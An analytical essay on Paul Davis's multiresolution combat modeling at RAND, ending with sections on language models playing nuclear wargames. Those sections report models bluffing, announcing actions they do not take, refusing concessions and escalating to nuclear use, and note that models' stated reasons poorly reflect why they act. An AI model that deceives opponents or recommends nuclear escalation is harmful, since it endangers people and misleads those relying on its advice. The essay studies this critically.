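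Other simplifications need a correction. Chemists calculate the properties of a gas as if it were extremely thin, then add a small term for its actual density. The same approach works in the invented halt example, where the enemy stops after 6.18 days, at 309 km. Suppose air defenses halve every shooter's effectiveness for the first two days. The defender has 240 shooter-days in that period, so it makes 120 fewer kills. Making up those kills delays the halt to 6.70 days, at about 335 km, so the simple model needs a correction of 8.5 percent. If the defender has no shooters in place at the start, the correction is only 1 percent, because few shooters are present during the two days of reduced effectiveness. An analyst therefore could not safely use a correction calibrated for one situation in the other.

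Davis and Bigelow tried a similar shortcut in a case where Air Force aircraft became fully effective after two days and Navy aircraft after six. They used four days for both. This made the number of effective aircraft wrong between days four and six, but hardly changed the curve of cumulative kills. Averaging over the whole campaign, without separating the periods before and after air defenses were suppressed, worked less well. They concluded that blurring distinct phases of a battle is among the worst approximations an analyst can make.

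When algebra cannot usefully connect the two levels, an analyst can run the detailed model many times and fit a simpler model, called a metamodel, to the results. Davis and Bigelow want the analyst to use causal theory to choose the form of the equation before estimating its coefficients statistically, and in a 2003 report they called the result a motivated metamodel.

The air-attack example shows why the equation's form matters. Suppose an analyst fits an equation near the base case of 100 vehicles killed a day, and the equation adds the separate effects of aircraft, sorties and kills per sortie. Halving any one input removes 50 kills, so the equation predicts minus 50 kills a day when all three are halved. Multiplying the inputs gives the correct answer, 12.5. Basing the form on theory prevents absurd results outside the range of the data if the theory is right, but it doesn't correct errors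 in the detailed model that produced the data.

### When two models are consistent

Davis and Bigelow test whether a simple model and a detailed one are consistent by asking whether both give nearly the same answer to the question at issue. That answer may be the shape of a curve on a briefing chart or the ranking of several options. They consider it wrong to use the common test, which is to run both models from the same starting point, aggregate the detailed model's final state, and check whether it matches the simple model's final state.

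Whether the two models in the halt example are consistent depends on the decision. The difference between 309 and 335 km does not matter if the question is whether the enemy reaches an objective 600 km away. But if the defender needs an airfield at 320 km, the simple model without its correction gives the wrong answer.

Others were less hopeful about aggregation. Robert Axtell's 1992 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon examined why aggregation is so difficult, and Davis and Bigelow describe his conclusions as "a good deal more gloomy than ours". At RAND, Richard Hillestad and Mario Juncosa derived the conditions under which a single pair of Lanchester equations exactly reproduces a battle among many types of weapon. The conditions were stringent, and some observers concluded that the simple equations were useless.

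A simple model that gives every tank the average kill rate is exact only while the mix of good and poor tanks stays the same. In an invented example, Blue has 100 good tanks that each kill two enemy vehicles a day and 100 poor ones that each kill one, an average of 1.5 per tank. If Blue loses 25 of each kind, the remaining 150 tanks kill 225 vehicles a day, as the average predicts. If Blue loses 50 good tanks instead, the remaining 150 kill only 200, and the average overstates their strength by 12.5 percent. An intelligent enemy will try to destroy the best tanks first, which changes the mix.

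Davis and Bigelow reply that critics confuse an exact match with a useful approximation. Physicists and chemists rely on many aggregate laws that hold only on average and over suitable scales of time and space. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects aggregation in principle, but the analyst still has to show that the error is small enough for the decision. Davis and Bigelow say that analysts can often judge this by understanding the problem, without computing the error, though they admit the error can be hard to estimate. If two services are fighting over a budget, the losing side may not accept an expert's assurance that the error doesn't matter.

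Davis thinks calibration, the adjustment of a model to agree with other models or with data, should run in both directions. Analysts can run a detailed model over a representative range of cases to set the inputs of a simple one. They can also use historical loss rates to correct a detailed model whose units fight too efficiently. In *An introduction to variable-resolution modeling*, Davis (1995) warned that the consistency achieved by tuning separately built models is sometimes "more apparent than real". Software can pass numbers between two models even when they use the same term, such as "force ratio", for different things. Once analysts have tuned two models to agree, that agreement is no longer independent evidence for either.

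### Why the missiles killed fewer vehicles

Davis tested these ideas on a discrepancy between two RAND simulations of ATACMS, an Army missile that would release BAT submunitions, which home in on armored vehicles. RAND simulated the missile's use against an invading column for two summer studies by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. In the 1996 simulation, each missile killed about three vehicles, which was fewer than many people expected. In the 1998 simulation, each missile killed only a fifth to a tenth as many.

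The 1996 case had entirely open terrain, while the 1998 case had many trees. Armored vehicles made up 458 of the 504 vehicles in 1996 and 104 of 543 in 1998. They were 50 to 100 meters apart in 1996 and about 350 meters apart on average in 1998. But Davis, Bigelow and McEver (2000), in *Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation*, pointed out that none of these differences was an obvious explanation. The Army officer choosing the targets aimed only at clearings, and the submunitions preferred armored vehicles to trucks and searched a circle at least four kilometers in radius.

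The detailed simulation had too many variables to make the cause clear, and it took too much labor to run for many scenarios. The three researchers therefore built PEM, a small model for a personal computer. In PEM, groups of armored vehicles move along a road and cross a clearing. The defender times a salvo to land when a chosen group should be in the middle of the clearing. The error in arrival time grows with the age of the last targeting information. PEM calculates how many vehicles are in the open and within the weapon's footprint when the weapon arrives, then how many of those the weapon kills.

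The effect of delay depended on the terrain and the spacing of the vehicles. In the 1998 simulation, the targeting information was between 11 and 20 minutes old when the missiles landed. The armored vehicles moved at 76 km an hour, so they covered roughly 14 to 25 km in that time. If the officer misjudged their average speed by 25 percent, they would be 3.5 to 6.3 km from where he expected them. In open desert, a long, dense column would still have plenty of vehicles under the missile. At a typical aim point in the 1996 simulation, a missile could arrive at any time in a window of 25 or 30 minutes and still achieve its maximum number of kills. In wooded country, a small group might already be back under the trees when the missile arrived.

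The researchers calibrated PEM by treating the simulation's output much like experimental data. When the footprint held up to about eight armored vehicles, a two-missile salvo killed about 40 percent of them on average. Beyond eight, the number of kills leveled off because a salvo carries a limited number of submunitions. With 20-minute-old information, the average 1998 salvo found only 1.85 armored vehicles in its footprint. Forty percent of that is 0.74 kills per salvo, or 0.37 per missile. This is about an eighth of the 1996 figure and within the range that had puzzled RAND.

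The fit was rough, since the researchers drew the curve by eye and left out some points they had reason to think were artifacts. The meaning of "clearing" was also uncertain. PEM uses a single number for a clearing's width, but the detailed simulation contained only terrain data. An open area seen by a distant surveillance aircraft could turn out to be broken up by small stands of trees when the weapon arrived.

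They then used PEM to explore cases that RAND had not simulated in detail. The table shows some results from their full report, Davis, Bigelow and McEver (2000), *Effects of Terrain, Maneuver Tactics, and C4ISR*, in armored vehicles killed per two-missile salvo. Clearings average 12 km across in open terrain, 3 km in mixed terrain and 1 km in the most closed terrain.

| Column | Timing error | Open | Mixed | Most closed |
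|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tight (50 m apart, groups of 100) | None | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Very tight | 16 minutes | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Dispersed (100 m apart, groups of 10) | None | 11 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dispersed | 16 minutes | 6.0 | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| Very dispersed (200 m apart, groups of 5) | None | 6.2 | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Very dispersed | 16 minutes | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.15 |

Effectiveness falls by a factor of roughly 100 from the best conditions to the worst, which is more than the separate effects multiplied together would predict. Starting from the top row in open terrain, spreading the column out very widely cuts kills from 12 to 6.2, moving to the most closed terrain cuts them from 12 to 1, and the timing error alone changes nothing. Multiplying these effects would predict about 0.5 kills with all three changes, but PEM gives 0.15, so an analyst who varied one factor at a time would overrate the missile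 more than threefold in these conditions.

The preferred weapon can change too. Against a very tight column in open terrain, the missile salvo kills 12 vehicles, and an F-16 with four sensor-fused weapons, which search a smaller area, kills 8.5. In the most closed terrain, the salvo kills one and the aircraft kills four. The researchers warned against comparing cost-effectiveness with PEM alone, partly because an enemy facing several good weapons has less reason to disperse.

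PEM could not reproduce everything that mattered in the detailed simulation. When two lines of vehicles crossed, the baseline search method could leave most submunitions falling harmlessly between them. Wrecks and noise from other vehicles also affected the result. Davis and his colleagues call such factors hidden variables, because a simple model leaves them out and their effects look random. Salvos with exactly five armored vehicles in the footprint averaged 2.37 kills, but individual results varied widely. The researchers therefore recommended PEM for scaling results between situations, not as a substitute for detailed work.

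The study makes a strong case that a small model can explain a large one, but it is much weaker evidence about war because the researchers calibrated PEM to simulations and never tested it against combat. They also used the same two summer studies to build the explanation and to judge the fit. If the simulated submunitions found their targets too easily, PEM would contain the same mistake. The researchers wrote that more empirical work was "badly needed".

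### Changing the perspective as well as the detail

Two people working at the same level of detail may still divide up a problem differently. An Air Force analyst may count the vehicles that aircraft destroy, while a Marine analyst may treat aircraft as a multiplier on the strength of ground troops. These choices lead to different trees. Multiperspective modeling lets users change the variables or representation through which they see a problem. Davis and Bigelow recommend offering a limited set of alternatives, because a program that let users choose any combination of inputs would become extremely complex. Davis (2000) combined multiperspective with multiresolution modeling to make exploratory analysis easier.

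*Broad and Selectively Deep* (Davis, 2023) proposes the combination for policy analysis generally. Analysts would present the whole problem through a relatively simple model and an accompanying story, both informed by richer models. They would go into detail where it matters and switch perspective where people disagree about what is important. They would plan for all of this at the start of a project, because simplifying the final briefing cannot add an input the model lacks.

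Urban planning is one of Davis's non-military examples. A plan may look different in strictly economic terms than to people who value a city's culture and character. For the redevelopment of an old market district, a broad model could compare housing, traffic, tax revenue and the survival of existing businesses. Analysts could model one junction in more detail if traffic there would decide whether the plan works. They could then look at the district as a place people are attached to, where the loss of a market hall counts as damage even if the new building earns more rent. A more detailed traffic model would not settle the disagreement between the economic and cultural perspectives, but showing both would make it clear that the disagreement is about values.

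The proposal is demanding for people who build models. Davis and Bigelow hoped in 1998 that further research would produce a primer on multiresolution design. Twenty-five years later, *Broad and Selectively Deep* still calls for textbook advice on motivated metamodeling and on building alternative perspectives. It also calls for tools that would warn users when they apply a simplification outside its proper range.

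## What Davis asks of AI in models and wargames

In the 1980s Davis tried to replace the scripts in combat models with artificial intelligence, at first with hand-written rules. His questions about those rules also apply to the large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that now play wargames.

### The automated wargame of the 1980s

Around 1979 the Pentagon began looking for a method that combined wargames with analytic modeling. Human games included allies, politics and the risk of nuclear escalation. But they were slow and expensive, and a single game could not show what a different president or Soviet leader would have done. RAND's solution, described in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983), was to replace the human teams with decision models and run many scenarios. In the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet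 side, a Blue Agent for the United States and NATO, and a third agent for other countries. A Force Agent calculated the results of combat. People could still take over any of these roles.

RAND demonstrated an early Red Agent in January 1981. It treated each situation as a point in a space of fifteen dimensions, such as the location and level of the conflict, found the nearest of a small number of prepared points, and took the action stored there. Its decisions were fast and plausible, but Davis (1984) called it "essentially a black box" in *RAND's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques*, a paper on political-military wargames. RAND moved to if-then rules, written in a programming language close enough to English that analysts with little programming experience could read and change them. One rule was that if NATO was mobilizing, Red took this as warning of a conventional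 war in Europe.

Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, describe an agent that used rules to choose among war plans analysts had written in advance. The agent assessed the situation, revised its assumptions about the opponent and other countries, and projected what would happen if it continued on its current course. It then narrowed the choice to one plan by deciding how far to escalate, what objectives to pursue and which strategy to follow.

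Before carrying out the plan, the Red Agent tested it in a "look-ahead", a game within the game against its own model of Blue. If the plan failed, Red usually tried another strategy, then other objectives, and finally a different level of escalation. Because Red's model of Blue could be wrong, Red could approve a plan that the actual Blue Agent then defeated.

The assessment used a tree of variables with status, prospects and risks at the top. Front-line positions and losses determined the status of the ground war, which fed into the status of the main theater and of the war as a whole. An agent that rated its status as good, its prospects as marginal and its risks as high might consolidate its gains and wind down the war.

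### Why RAND built several Ivans and Sams

Nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a war with the United States, and specialists disagreed. RAND therefore built alternative versions of each side, called "Ivans" and "Sams". Before writing detailed rules for each one, the analyst wrote a short essay on its worldview and temperament, then filled out a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and sketched decision trees for critical moments. Two Ivans could receive the same reports from the front and rate the risks differently. An Ivan could also have common human weaknesses, such as sticking with a failing strategy or exaggerating the danger of a surprise attack.

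Some planners preferred to consider only what an enemy could do, not what it was likely to do. Davis and colleagues replied that leaving out a model of the opponent's behavior means accepting an implicit one that may well be wrong. With several Ivans, specialists did not have to agree on a single model of Soviet behavior, because an analyst could test a strategy against all of them.

The rules were hard to write. Builders of "expert systems", the leading form of applied AI at the time, usually interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules. Davis had no such experts, because nobody had fought a nuclear war or a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He concluded that writing the rules required an explicit theory of how a decision proceeds, with a place for every rule. RAND put many rules into decision tables, which made it easier to see what cases they covered, and programmed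 the agents to warn the user when the agents had only the most general guidance.

Davis and his co-authors could not validate the agents against history either, so they proposed three standards: an agent should usually perform as well as the human control teams in wargames, consider the variables that experienced officials thought important, and help analysts see why they disagreed. An agent could meet these standards and still misjudge a real Soviet leader. The three researchers tried out their ideas in small seminar games and called their conclusions "inherently and unabashedly subjective". Davis had admitted in 1984 that the system still had far too few war plans and rules.

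The easiest benefit to defend is that analysts could vary the enemy's strategy. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) used alternative Soviet strategies in central Europe to show how critical the enemy's strategy was.

### Davis and Bracken's proposal

Davis returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022), written with Paul Bracken, who had reviewed the 1986 report. Davis and Bracken consider conflicts with countries that have weapons of mass destruction and advanced space, cyber and long-range precision weapons. They want AI to help wargame players, and the agents in simulations, understand how an uncertain or mistaken adversary might see the conflict. The look-ahead of the 1980s, in which Red could be wrong about Blue, was an early attempt at this.

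Davis and Bracken also want the AI to recognize that escalation could lead to a catastrophe with no winner, but that a conflict could also end with meaningful winners and losers. An AI that considered only catastrophe would be a poor guide to how an adversary who expects to win would behave. They discuss families of models, simulations and wargames that use several types of AI, as well as decision aids, with and without AI, based on theory, history, earlier wargames and exploratory work with simulations. The article appeared online in February 2022, before ChatGPT, and the journal later assigned it to a 2025 issue, so citations to Davis and Bracken (2025) refer to the same work.

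### Language models as players

An analyst can now describe a leader in a paragraph and have a language model play the part, without writing thousands of rules. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

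At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games.

Payne sees strategic sophistication in this. The models bluffed, kept track of reputations and often predicted each other well. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a ladder that runs up to 1,000. In games with deadlines, Claude relied on its opponents' reputations and misjudged them. In one, it had nearly won, but it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost to a sudden nuclear threat. Payne argues that such simulations could become a powerful tool if researchers calibrate them against human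 reasoning.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, reply that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error", because wargames exist to study human judgment and these games produce data about language models. The escalation does not surprise them, because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They would rather have AI write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's responses, and analyze the notes from human games.

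Davis's position falls between the two. He replaced human teams with automated ones, but he and his colleagues called the result a "game-structured simulation" and usually kept people in at least one role. His 2005 tutorial also called for human games alongside models, to draw on experienced commanders and unconventional thinkers. In those terms, Payne's tournament is a simulation containing decision models that nobody has validated. RAND's system also contained unvalidated decision models, but its analysts could read the rules behind each decision. A language model's written reasons are weaker evidence of why it acted than those rules were. In the open-ended games, for example, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

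The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, have tried something closer to Davis and Bracken's decision aids. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people chose AI assistants with set temperaments, such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor". Three-quarters of those surveyed, apparently three people out of four, said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This does not show that the suggestions were good. In earlier testing, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned toward negotiation even when this did not fit its assigned temperament. The behavior of a language model playing Ivan may therefore partly reflect the model's own tendencies.

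### Which of the nuclear results would survive Davis's test

The plan below applies exploratory analysis to Payne's games, but it is not Davis's own.

| Dimension | In Payne's games | Values to combine | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three models, playing each other and themselves | Any of the three on either side | 9 |
| Crisis | Seven scenarios | The same seven | 7 |
| Deadline | Built into some scenarios | Each scenario with and without one | 2 |
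| Leaders | One cautious, one risk-taking | Either temperament on either side | 4 |
| Scoring | The side that escalates further gains territory | This rule, or one under which escalation can lose territory | 2 |

This gives 1,008 combinations, or 10,080 games if each is played ten times. At Payne's average of about 37,000 words a game, the models would produce some 375 million words of reasoning.

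Under the scoring rule in Payne's simulation, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. A player who concedes will therefore usually lose territory. This rule may partly explain why the models never conceded and why willingness to escalate paid off.

Other experiments already give some idea of what would survive. The 95 percent figure probably would not, because it counts whole games, and even a small chance of nuclear use on each turn adds up. If each player had an independent 5 percent chance per turn, about 80 percent of games of average length would include nuclear use. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which had no deadline. In an earlier experiment with a different design, Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose "escalate" only once in more than 700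 decisions about geopolitical crises.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the country and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences about threats to national survival and possible nuclear strikes. In those scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models. These are shares of single answers, so they neither confirm nor contradict a count of whole games.

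Payne's finding that the presentation of a crisis can change what a model does has better support. His own evidence is limited, because the deadlines came with different scenarios. But *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight of its models escalated more when the scenario emphasized coercion. The added sentences in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark increased nuclear choices for three of eight models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of history and varied only the language before asking for a final move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A model's restraint in one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

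The evidence only partly supports Payne's descriptions of the models' personalities, such as Claude as a "calculating hawk". Jensen and colleagues found that 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in decisions about escalation, but no pair differed significantly in decisions about whether to build nuclear weapons.

It is still unclear why the models in Payne's game made no concessions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older experiment in which no model de-escalated over a simulated 14-day crisis. This suggests the pattern is not unique to Payne's game, but only changing the game's scoring rule would show how much it contributes to the pattern.

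Assumptions about the adversary may be the hardest to control. Seven of the eight models in the benchmark chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. That may be reasonable, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot judge it with their design. But the models relied on their own assumptions about North Korea, which are the kind of implicit model Davis warned about in 1986. An analyst using a language model to play Red would have to specify several versions of North Korea and check that the model played them differently.

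### Whether cheap AI makes simple models unnecessary

In his 2005 tutorial, Davis described the need for both simple and detailed models and wrote that "none of this changes with super-fast computing". Current AI does more than speed up calculation, so this claim needs to be reexamined.

AI has weakened the practical case for simple models, because much of the labor that once made rich models slow and expensive is disappearing. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, far more than any program of human games could produce. Snow Globe can respond to moves that nobody programmed in advance, whereas RAND's agents could only choose among prepared plans. An analyst can ask a language model a commander's question in ordinary words, even if no existing simulation has an input for it.

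Researchers still have to understand the results. To make sense of their 380,000 answers, Jensen and colleagues gave the models a handful of fixed options and reported a single headline rate for escalation. Payne placed actions described in words on a numerical ladder. Both needed a simple representation to see any pattern in what the models did. The answers were also unstable. When the same escalation prompt was run five times with the options shuffled, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. More runs can measure this instability, but they cannot explain it or show whether a real leader would behave the same way.

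Cheap AI therefore weakens Davis's argument about cost and strengthens his argument about comprehension, since there is now far more output to comprehend. AI could also help build the simple models. An analyst could run a language-model Red thousands of times and fit a small decision table to its choices, much as RAND fitted PEM to its missile simulation. Officials could then dispute the table line by line. If no small table came close to predicting Red's choices, officials would have good reason not to base a plan on that Red.
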